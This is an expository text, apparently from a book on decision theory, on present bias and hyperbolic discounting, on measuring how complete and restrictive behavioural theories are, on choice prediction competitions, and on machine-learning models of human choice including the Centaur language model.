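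The first experiment added questions that left out the most common colour, and the data no longer clearly favoured any account of what people remembered. In the second, which used new proportions of colours, remembering the two most common colours was enough for nearly every question, and a model of people who did so fitted best. In the third, many questions compared the two rarest colours, and a model of people who kept track of all four fitted almost a million times better than the two-colour model.

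These results count against a fixed limit of one colour, but the experimenters changed the displays as well as the questions. They chose the later displays partly to make the models' predictions easier to tell apart, so some of the shift may come from sharper tests and not from changes in what people did. The effect of task order in the second experiment is better evidence. People who began with questions that always included the most common colour seemed to keep remembering only two colours when the questions got harder. Among those who began with the harder mix, the four-colour model did almost as well as the two-colour one. Lee and colleagues showed that people adapt to what a task demands, but they did not measure how much effort it takes to attend to more colours, so they could not show that people adapt by the best possible amount.

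### A good procedure and a wrong answer

Even if the model's assumptions about the value of time and accuracy are right, it justifies only the method of estimating, not the resulting estimate, just as the noise model justifies a way of judging bets but not each refusal. The woman who stops 2 minutes short has used her time well, but her prediction could still be improved. So could the answers of the subjects who saw the wheel. If a subject who answered 25 met one who answered 45, they would learn that the wheel caused most of the difference. They would have no reason to defend either number, and could reasonably settle on something in between.

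The defence also depends on which operations the theorist includes in the model. A person who knows that she usually stops short could move her final answer a little further from the anchor, which takes almost no time, but the model omits this step. Adding it would not always help, because enlarging an adjustment also enlarges its random errors, and she may not know in which direction the truth lies. But where she does know, as with the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, this quick correction could do better than the strategy that is optimal in the model.

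## Present bias: plans that people later abandon

People often plan to do one thing and then do another when the time comes, although they have learned nothing new. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) repeats an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they tend to put the job off, though it will then take an hour longer. Economists call this present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

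### Constant and changing discount rates

Under exponential discounting, the standard model, a utility of u that arrives in t weeks is worth δᵗ·u today, where the weekly discount factor δ is usually a little below 1. A woman choosing between a reward worth x in T weeks and a reward worth y that comes k weeks later therefore compares δᵀ·x with δᵀ⁺ᵏ·y. Dividing both by δᵀ leaves x and δᵏ·y, so her choice depends on the gap k between the rewards but not on T. However impatient she is, she will not change her plan merely because the dates have come closer.

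In the early 1980s the psychologist George Ainslie found that many people did not fit this model. As Said (2018) recounts in *Hyperbolic discounting*, they preferred $50 now to $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months to $100 in nine months. A hyperbolic curve, under which a reward after t months keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, fits both choices. If k is 0.25, $100 in six months is worth $40 now, so someone choosing between the first pair takes the $50. In the second pair, $50 in three months is worth $28.57 now and $100 in nine months is worth $30.77, so they choose the $100.

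Economists more often use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting:

U = u(x₀) + β·[δ·u(x₁) + δ²·u(x₂) + …]

Here x₀ is what happens now, and x₁, x₂ and so on are what happens later. This is exponential discounting if β is 1, but a β below 1 reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same additional share, however soon it comes.

Setting β = 0.8 and δ = 1 keeps the sums simple in the tax return example. In February both dates are in the future, so seven hours count as 5.6 and eight hours as 6.4, and the woman plans to work on April 1. When that day arrives, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so she postpones the job.

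### Money, work and commitment

To estimate β, many experimenters ask people to divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, with interest on whatever they leave for later. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 such estimates from 28 articles. The average β was about 0.95. It was 0.88 for tedious work and 0.98 for money, where the difference from 1 could be due to chance. With a β of 0.88, eight hours in two weeks' time count as 7.04, so the woman in the example would narrowly keep to her plan.

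The figure for work comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and researchers seem somewhat more likely to report results that show present bias. Two corrections for this selective reporting give a β for work of 0.90 and 0.93, and a third gives 0.99, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

People may show less present bias over money than over work because they can save or borrow money. Someone who takes $20 today can spend it later, but an hour of work is unpleasant when she does it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, tested both in one study and found very little inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. Even these estimates for work may be too low. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater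 when the choice was certain to take effect, but many experiments carry out only one of a subject's choices, drawn at random.

A person who knows she will abandon a plan has a reason to restrict her own later choices, which economists call commitment. An exponential discounter has no such reason. In the experiment by Augenblick and his colleagues, people who showed more present bias over work were more likely to want a binding commitment.

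People also accept commitments outside the laboratory. In a 2006 study in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers a savings account that locked up their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28% opened one. In another field experiment, workers paid by output could set themselves a target that lowered their pay if they missed it and added nothing if they met it. They did so 36% of the time. The option raised the output of those who accepted it by 6%, about as much as an 18% rise in the rate of pay would have.

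Most people in both studies turned the commitment down. They may not have had a self-control problem, may not have foreseen it, or may have wanted to stay flexible in case something came up. Not everyone who accepts a commitment needs one, either. Mariana Carrera and her colleagues offered gym members two kinds of contract, one that rewarded them for going more often and one that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second, which suggests that some of them were signing up without much thought.

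### A reward that may never arrive

The biologist Peter Sozou offered a reason in 1998 for discounting hyperbolically. A promised reward may fall through, because the person who owes it goes bankrupt or a rival takes it first. If this happens at a constant and known rate λ, called the hazard rate, the chance that the reward is still available after t months is e^(−λt). A person who weights rewards by this chance discounts exponentially. But she usually does not know λ. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out what follows:

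1. Suppose she thinks low hazard rates are likelier than high ones, with probability density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). The average rate is then k.
2. Her chance of getting the reward is the average of e^(−λt) over all these rates, or the integral of (1/k)·e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) from zero to infinity.
3. The integral is (1/k) ÷ (t + 1/k), which equals 1/(1 + kt).

The average of many exponential curves can be a hyperbola. A promise that has lasted for years is probably safe, so waiting another month adds less risk. Story and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's estimates of their chances of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and people whose estimates fell faster discounted more steeply.

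If the hazards are real, this justifies both of the choices that Ainslie observed, but it does not explain why anyone abandons a plan. Suppose the woman with k = 0.25 has chosen to wait for the $100. If the offer still stands after three months, her average estimate of the hazard rate falls from 1/4 to 1/7 per month. The $100 is now six months away and worth 100 ÷ (1 + 6/7), or $53.85, so she still prefers it to $50 now. Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection to Sozou's model in general terms, arguing that someone who still has to do her taxes as April 1 approaches should be even more determined not to postpone them.

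"Hyperbolic discounting" can describe how a person answers two different questions on the same day, or how she answers the same question on two different days. Only the second involves abandoning a plan, and an experiment that asks all its questions in one session measures only the first.

### A reward that may arrive early

In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, the uncertainty concerns when a reward will come. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries hold more calories and will probably ripen later, though either fruit may ripen early. Crows may also strip the bush first, at a constant hazard rate r. If a fruit worth V will probably ripen at time T, and q is the chance per day that it ripens before then, its expected value is:

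V·[∫₀ᵀ q·e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT)·e^(−rT)]

Suppose r is 0.10 and q is 0.04. The raspberries provide 100 calories and are due on day 10, and the blackberries provide 150 and are due on day 20. At the start, the raspberries are worth 47 to the bird and the blackberries 56, so it watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened just before day 10, the raspberries are worth nearly 100 and the blackberries only 82, so the bird does better to switch. The blackberries' chance of ripening early, which was part of their appeal, has dropped from 80% to 67%. If fruit could never ripen early, the ratio of the two values would stay constant and the bird would have no reason to switch.

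The bird gains by switching, so it would not want to bind itself in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people an urge that suits such conditions but misleads them when the dates are fixed. They cite experiments, pioneered by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, in which pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one and could change their choice later. Pecking a third key removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons pecked it often in the early rounds, but many of those that had kept switching to the small meal learned to use it.

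This account can justify giving up a plan when the reward really might have come early. It gives a person no reason to postpone a tax return whose length and dates she knows. Her urge to postpone it is a habit that works in other conditions, much like the comparisons that produce decoy effects.

### Temptation

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) explained commitment without supposing that a person's preferences change. In their model she ranks menus as well as the things on them. Each option has a value u, for how good she thinks it is, and a value v, for how tempting it is. A menu A is worth:

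U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

She picks the option with the highest total of u and v. Resisting a more tempting option reduces the value she gets by the difference in v. Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. If both are on the menu, she takes the salad, because its total is 5 and the burger's is 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3 to her. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5, so she would pay to keep the burger off the menu even though she would not eat it.

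The model can be tested against her choices because it implies that she will never prefer two menus combined to the better of the two alone. Someone who prefers the combined menu because she does not yet know what she will want contradicts the model.

If resisting is unpleasant, paying to avoid temptation is as reasonable as paying to avoid any other discomfort. The model gives less justification for giving in. If v for the burger rises to 4, she eats it, because 6 is more than 5, but the salad is still better by her own view of what is good, recorded in u. The burger is the right choice only if the strength of the temptation counts as a reason to eat it.

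### Seeing the future dimly

The person in *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) does not discount at all. She imagines how good a future event will be, but her impression contains cognitive noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. Like the chooser who sees amounts of money imprecisely, she corrects for this by moving her estimate towards a typical value. If the typical value is zero, her average estimate of an event worth u at a distance of t months is:

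u/(1 + αt)

The constant α is the variance of the noise at one month divided by the variance of the true values. The resulting curve is the same as Sozou's, but here it leads her to abandon a plan. Let α be 0.25 and treat Ainslie's dollar amounts as utilities. Three months before the smaller reward is available, the two rewards seem worth 28.57 and 30.77, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the three months have passed, she sees the smaller reward clearly and values it at 50, while the larger one is still six months away and seems worth only 40, so on average she takes the smaller reward.

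Gabaix and Laibson cite suggestive evidence from monkeys. On an abstract computer task, the animals chose as if a reward lost 10% of its value with each second of delay. When the same choice took the form of a foraging task, they discounted very little. Their model also predicts that people will be more patient when they have more experience or more time to think.

The person in the model does not want to commit herself, because she does not foresee a lapse of self-control. The model therefore cannot explain why the workers set themselves targets, although Gabaix and Laibson allow that ordinary present bias may also play a role. They say this sort of discounting has no normative weight, because the person would wait if she had full information. Her estimates may be the best she can make, but an adviser who sees the future more clearly has good grounds to recommend the later reward.

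### Errors in valuing delayed payments

People may find delayed payments hard to value even when the amount and date are plain. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by adapting the riskless mirrors that Oprea had used for lotteries to remove the delay from payments. A subject valued "$50 shrunk 12 times" instead of "$50 in 12 months". Each step took off 4%, and the experimenters paid the result at once. The right answer is $30.64, and any other answer can only reduce her earnings.

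In the mirror tasks, payments shrank a number of times but nobody had to wait for them. The 500 subjects undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. With real delays, impatience fell as the delays grew, and the equivalent fall in the mirrors was 86% as strong. When the researchers fitted the beta-delta formula to the mirrors, they got a β of 0.85. Subjects' answers to the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.34.

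In a second experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments, rated how sure they were of each answer and answered some questions twice. Impatience fell only a tenth as much in answers that were both confident and consistent as in the others. A version with food-delivery vouchers instead of hypothetical money gave similar results. When the experimenters wrote amounts or dates as long arithmetic sums and gave people 25 seconds to answer, the pattern grew stronger. They had told subjects in the money tasks to assume that every payment would arrive, so the hazards Sozou described are unlikely to be the main cause.

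One part of the pattern did not look like error. When both payments were moved several months into the future, people's implied yearly discount rate fell by three to four percentage points, even though the gap between the payments stayed the same and the problem should have been just as difficult. In the mirrors the rate moved the other way, and the fall was not linked to people's doubts about their answers. True present bias over money therefore seems to exist, but it is much smaller than the curve alone suggests.

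Bernheim and colleagues found that mirrors and stated confidence can both mislead, though they tested them on lotteries, not delays. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) concede that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether doubt is a sign of a mistake. They stand by the conclusion about delay because the evidence from doubt, inconsistency, the mirrors and the harder sums all supports it.

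The four are less independent than they appear, since carelessness could produce them all, just as it can make people seem to have a taste for long shots. Subjects chose their answers from a list that ran from the full payment down to $2. The right answer is $48 for $50 shrunk once and $1.62 for $50 shrunk 84 times. If one answer in five were random and the rest exact, the averages would be about $43.60 and $6.50, which already looks hyperbolic.

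Carelessness would still be a mistake, however, and the careful answers about delays support Enke and his colleagues. People who were sure and consistent came close to exponential discounting, whereas with lotteries, people who understood the mirrors still avoided risk. Some of these consistent people may have found the questions easy, for instance because they would always wait. People who doubt their answers also seem less attached to them. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that such people were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

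### Which self counts

Impatience is not a mistake in itself. A person can care less about later rewards and still carry out her plans, as long as she discounts at a constant rate. She may also have good reasons to hurry. Story and colleagues describe a lawyer, paid by the hour, who buys a quick sandwich on weekdays but queues for a better lunch at weekends.

Abandoning a plan is different because the same person judges the same options in two ways. If she miscalculated or could not see the later reward clearly, she can correct the error by her own standards. But present bias over work seems to remain when people know exactly what the tasks involve. In February the woman thinks it would be foolish to postpone her tax return, and on April 1 she thinks it sensible, so the result of the reflective test depends on the day we ask her. Such a reversal shows only that her two judgments conflict,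 though economists often treat it as a sign that the choice could be improved.

Most people side with the planner, who is not under pressure and holds the same view on every day before April 1. But she does not have to do the work, and she may forget how tiring it is. Agreement among all the selves before April 1 proves little when only the April self has to work the seven hours. The demand for commitment is weak evidence too, because the planner signs the contract. Better evidence would be people choosing the same restriction again after living under it.

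In some cases we do not need to choose between the two. Suppose the tax return takes seven hours on April 1 and an hour longer for every two weeks of delay, and the final deadline is June 10. On April 1 the woman postpones it because she expects to do it on April 15, and eight hours then count as only 6.4 now. On April 15 she postpones it again, because nine hours in two weeks count as 7.2, less than the eight she faces that day. She keeps postponing for the same reason and spends twelve hours on the return on June 10. On April 1 those twelve hours counted as 9.6, more than the seven she would have spent that day, so even by her standards on April 1 she should have done the return then.

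## Prediction contests: how much of human choice the models capture

The beta-delta formula reproduces the choices of a woman who keeps postponing her tax return, but it may predict other choices badly. Researchers often pick a problem because they expect people to depart from some theory, so we cannot judge a theory by the famous problems alone. To measure a theory's overall accuracy, researchers test it on many problems and score its predictions of answers the theorist has not seen.

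### The share of behaviour a theory captures

No theory can predict every answer, because people who price the same lottery state different amounts. Whether a score is good therefore depends on how much anyone could predict. Someone who forecasts correctly 55% of the time whether a share price will rise is doing very well, while an astronomer who was right 55% of the time about the position of Mars would be doing terribly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make a similar comparison and propose a scale that allows for this difference:

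completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − smallest achievable error)

Researchers estimate the smallest achievable error with a lookup table. They average the answers to each lottery in one part of the data and use that average to predict the answers in the rest. With enough answers per lottery, no rule based only on the prizes and probabilities can do noticeably better.

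They applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich had stated for 50 lotteries. They estimated each theory's parameters on nine tenths of the answers, tested the theory on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the stated amount.

| Rule | Error | Completeness |
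|---|---|---|
| Average payoff (the naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Of the 38.23 points of error that a rule could have removed, expected utility removed 4.14 and prospect theory removed 36.43. Almost all of prospect theory's remaining error comes from differences among students' answers to the same lottery. To predict much better, a theorist would need to know more about each student.

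A model that scores well on one kind of problem may not score well on another. All 50 lotteries had two outcomes, whereas McGranaghan and colleagues used mixtures with three outcomes to find the combination of effects that prospect theory does not allow. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip of each sequence from the first seven. The best theory they tried was only 24% complete.

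### How much a theory rules out

A theory may fit well because it is right or because it could fit almost anything. The second possibility is the main complaint about resource-rational models. To tell the two apart, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit theories to made-up answers. For each set of answers, they divide the theory's smallest possible error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a theory that can fit any behaviour and 1 for a theory that fits the made-up answers no better than the naive rule.

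Suppose we use only two lotteries, and people value a 10% chance of $25 at $8 and a 90% chance of $25 at $12. The naive rule predicts $2.50 and $22.50, so its squared errors are 30.25 and 110.25, or 140.5 in total.

- **Prospect theory.** A version with a straight value function and a weighting curve with two parameters can match both amounts exactly, so its ratio is 0. It could match any other pair of amounts below $25, as long as the better lottery had the higher value.
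- **Expected utility.** A power utility function has only one parameter. The best it can do is to value the 10% chance at almost nothing and the 90% chance at about $12. This leaves a squared error of 64, and a ratio of 64 ÷ 140.5 = 0.46.

With more lotteries, prospect theory has to fit them all with the same curve, which is harder. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang used the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved gains and 100 made-up sets of answers, all of which respected dominance:

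| Theory | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, curved value function, two-parameter weighting | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, straight value function, two-parameter weighting | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, curved value function, one-parameter weighting | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory captured 71% of the made-up behaviour on average, so much of its 95% on real answers reflects its flexibility. Most of the remaining fit comes from the weighting curve. Making the value function linear lowers completeness by only four points and makes the theory much more restrictive. Expected utility rules out far more behaviour, including most of what the students did.

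These figures depend on how the researchers generate the random answers. When they changed the process slightly, the full theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. For lotteries with three outcomes, it was 0.50.

### Predicting a new group of people

In these tests, the theorist fits the parameters to answers from the same students. To predict what a new group will do, she has to take the parameters from earlier studies. Economists expect their theories to transfer to new groups better than flexible algorithms do, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) treats this portability as a third property to measure, along with completeness and restrictiveness.

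Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters, excluding loss aversion, from 166 papers covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. The averages confirm the familiar pattern that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In one common formula for the weighting curve, the average estimates imply that people treat a 10% chance as about 18% and a 90% chance as about 81%. A new study is also almost certain to find that people respond too little to changes in probability.

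People respond too little to differences in probability, and how much too little is hard to predict. Sensitivity to probability averages 0.68, where 1 would mean that people respond in full. A group with a sensitivity of 0.5 would treat a 10% chance as about 25%, and a group with 0.9 would treat it as about 12%. Imai and colleagues allowed for many features of each study, such as its subjects, payments and type of question. These features explained 49.5% of the variation in the curvature of the value function, but only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity and 20.9% of the variation in the general height of the weighting curve.

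The best single predictor was how people were asked. Value functions looked less curved, for example, when people worked down a list than when they chose between two options. Prospect theory treats its parameters as a person's attitudes to money and chance, which should not depend on how a question is asked. The studies differed in other ways too, so the method may not be the cause.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, predicted the Zurich students' answers using parameters drawn at random from a range based on this meta-analysis, without fitting them to the data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has with fitted parameters. Expected utility kept 85%, but its completeness with fitted parameters was much lower. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the lottery is worth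 to them, kept 3%.

Her results also change how flexible prospect theory appears. The formula allows a wide range of behaviour, but the published parameters exclude most of it. Prospect theory with these parameters therefore makes definite predictions that could turn out wrong. The predictions are less accurate than the 95% suggests, but their accuracy doesn't come from fitting the parameters to the choices being predicted.

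### The choice prediction competitions

A theorist who tests her own theory may unintentionally favour it. In a choice prediction competition, the organisers do the testing instead. They publish people's choices in some problems, competitors submit models, and the organisers score the models on problems the competitors have not seen. In 2015, the psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues ran the first of the two competitions described here. Their paper *From Anomalies to Forecasts* introduced a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools).

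BEAST has the chooser estimate each option's average payoff and combine it with the results of a few imagined draws, without a utility function or weighting curve. Some draws follow the stated odds and favour the option that does better most of the time. In other, distorted draws, the chooser may think only of the worst payoff, treat all the payoffs as equally likely, or attend only to whether she wins or loses. Treating the payoffs as equally likely makes a 10% chance of $25 look like an even chance, so the model can produce a taste for long shots without assuming one.

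*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the next competition, held in 2018. Competitors had data on 210 problems, including versions of the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, and had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. Some problems hid the probabilities. People chose repeatedly, at first without feedback and later with it.

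The organisers expressed each score as an equivalent number of observations. If a model scores 15, its predictions are about as accurate as those we could make by watching 15 people choose and taking their average. The results for the main contest, which drew 20 submissions, were as follows:

- The winner scored 23.7. It used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and its inputs included BEAST's predictions and the tendencies BEAST assumes.
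- The runner-up scored 22.7 with no machine learning at all. It was a behavioural model that drew heavily on BEAST.
- The only submission that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

The top of the ranking is uncertain, since 14 of the other submissions did not do significantly worse than the winner.

Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with older theories on 48 of the new problems, all with known probabilities and no feedback. BEAST scored 15.24, and its predicted choice rates were typically about 10 percentage points off. Prospect theory with random error scored 7.24 and was typically about 14 points off. Without random error, prospect theory predicts that everyone makes the same choice, and it scored 0.97, which is worse than predicting from one person's observed choice. The comparison did not include expected utility. BEAST had used more data than the other theories,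 but the extra data came from problems with feedback or unknown probabilities, which those theories do not cover.

Prospect theory has done better in other contests. *Beyond analytic bounds* discusses a 2022 comparison of 58 published models on 19 datasets, in which a variant of prospect theory came first both for gains and for gambles that mix gains and losses. The comparison left out models like BEAST, and the article argues that this omission casts doubt on the conclusions psychologists drew from it.

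### Ten thousand problems

Machine learning without theory may have done badly in 2018 because 210 problems are too few to learn from. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as in any earlier dataset (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021).

They used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, they kept the rule that multiplies each utility by its probability, but let a network learn the utility function from the data. The result shows how well expected utility can do when the utility function can take any form. For prospect theory, a network also learned the weighting curve. They then removed restrictions until the network could use all the information about both gambles in any way. The table shows how often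 each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose, on problems not used to train it.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, any value function and weighting curve | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Network without restrictions | 84.8% |

Expected utility does far better here than its 11% completeness would suggest, because in many pairs one gamble is plainly more attractive, and most theories predict that people will choose it. The completeness score gives no credit for predictions that a comparison of average payoffs would also get right.

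The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Regret theory allows this, but expected utility and the usual form of prospect theory do not. Peterson and colleagues tried to put what the unrestricted network had learned into a readable model, the mixture of theories. It contains two utility functions and two weighting curves, and which ones it uses depends on the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles. One of the utility functions shows loss aversion, and one of the curves gives too much weight to small probabilities. People therefore seem to show these patterns in some kinds of problem and not in others. Across the whole dataset, people overweighted small probabilities much less than in the classic studies.

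The mixture does not use the theories when every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. It instead predicts that a fixed share of people will pick the worse gamble. Later researchers found that choices in this dataset leaned towards fifty-fifty even when one gamble dominated the other, and suspected that the online participants' decisions were unusually noisy. The networks may therefore have partly learned how often online participants stop paying attention, a problem that also makes Oprea's mirror results harder to interpret.

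With this much data, the unrestricted network beat BEAST. In the published version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that combining BEAST with gradient boosting does better still. On two large datasets, the combined model beat neural networks trained on extensive data as well as dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than the choices people had made in other settings did. So theory still improves predictions when data are plentiful, even if the theory alone predicts less well than a network.

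The advantage of models built on BEAST may hold only when people see numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tested lotteries described in words, where one option might offer consistency but no surprisingly high reward. Models that used no behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models built on BEAST.

### Games against people who think a few steps ahead

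In some decisions, one person's best choice depends on what another person does. In this example from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues' data, two players choose A, B or C at the same time. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the mirror image.

| Her choice | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
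| C | 30 | 100 | 60 |

If both play A, neither can gain by switching, because B and C give lower payoffs against A. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the standard theory predicts that rational players who expect each other to be rational will reach one.

Many people instead seem to reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player expects a random opponent, so she compares the row averages (40, 33 and 63) and plays C. In the simplest version, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and plays A, which earns 70 against C. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which the economist Colin Camerer and two colleagues proposed in 2004, the population contains a mix of levels, and each player chooses the best reply to the mix of levels below her own.

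Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this model on 16,660 choices from 359 games in which no option was always worse than another. Random guessing was wrong 66% of the time, the model 49% and the lookup table 41%, so the model was 68% complete. It was 97% complete on games in which one option was much better than the others against a random opponent. The model is also very restrictive, unlike prospect theory. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that it fitted most made-up patterns of play badly but real play much better. A simpler model, in which everyone is a level-1 player who sometimes makes mistakes, was more accurate and more restrictive.

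People who depart from the equilibrium in this way may be choosing well. Suppose 30% of opponents play A, 20% play B and 50% play C. Playing C then earns 59 on average, while the equilibrium choice, A, earns 49. A theory that predicts equilibrium play will be wrong about a woman who chooses C, even though C is her best reply to the people she faces. It is less clear that she has a good reason for choosing it, since she could pick the row with the highest average across the columns without thinking about her opponent. If almost everyone else played C, the same habit would earn her about 60 when she could have had about 70.

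Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths gathered a much larger dataset for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), with over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted choices better than the leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network into an interpretable model that predicted almost as well. In this model, a game's complexity affects both how well players reason about their opponents and how reliably they choose the best reply. A theory that gives each person a fixed level of reasoning leaves out this effect. The finding fits the view that people do worse when the calculation is harder, but it doesn't show whether they put in as much effort as the stakes deserve.

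### A language model trained on experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Schulz and colleagues (2024) set out to predict behaviour in almost any psychology experiment with a single model. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, and trained it further on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments, which they had written out in ordinary language. The experiments cover memory and learning as well as gambling, so expected utility and prospect theory do not apply to many of them. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts choices well in data set aside for testing. The extra training also made its internal workings more similar to human brain activity.

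Centaur's makers see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well on its makers' own benchmark, but questions whether a system that reproduces people's answers must work as their minds do. It argues that anyone interpreting such results must examine the training data carefully. This is a sensible precaution, because Centaur learned from millions of answers to the kinds of question its makers test it on.

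Centaur may meet Friedman's standard of prediction without explaining the choices, because a network of this size could probably learn made-up answers about as well as the real ones. Its predictions can still help theorists, much as an unrestricted network helped Peterson and colleagues find what prospect theory was missing.

### What a score can tell us about the chooser

Even if a network perfectly predicts how many people will pick a dominated gamble, its predictions give nobody a reason to pick it. A model trained only on people's first choices also cannot be used to determine which of those choices they would stand by after reflection.

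Nor does a low score for a rational model show that people choose badly. The version of expected utility that was 11% complete assumes that all the students share one utility function. Suppose instead that there are two people, who both maximise expected utility. One loves risk, and her utility is the square of the prize. The other hates risk, and his utility is its cube root. They value the lotteries from the earlier example as follows:

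| | 10% chance of $25 | 90% chance of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Her value | $7.91 | $23.72 |
| His value | $0.03 | $18.23 |
| Average of the two | $3.97 | $20.97 |
| Average payoff | $2.50 | $22.50 |

On average, the two people overvalue the long shot and undervalue the likely gain, as prospect theory predicts. No single power function can produce both patterns, yet neither person has violated an axiom.

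Such differences probably do not explain all of the Zurich results. Einsiedler also treated the published parameters as describing a population of different people, and found that expected utility could not produce answers as widely spread as the students'. Some of the students may have made errors, and others may have given extra weight to the worst outcome, as Buchak thinks a rational person can. Either would lower expected utility's score, but only the students who made errors would have a reason to choose differently.
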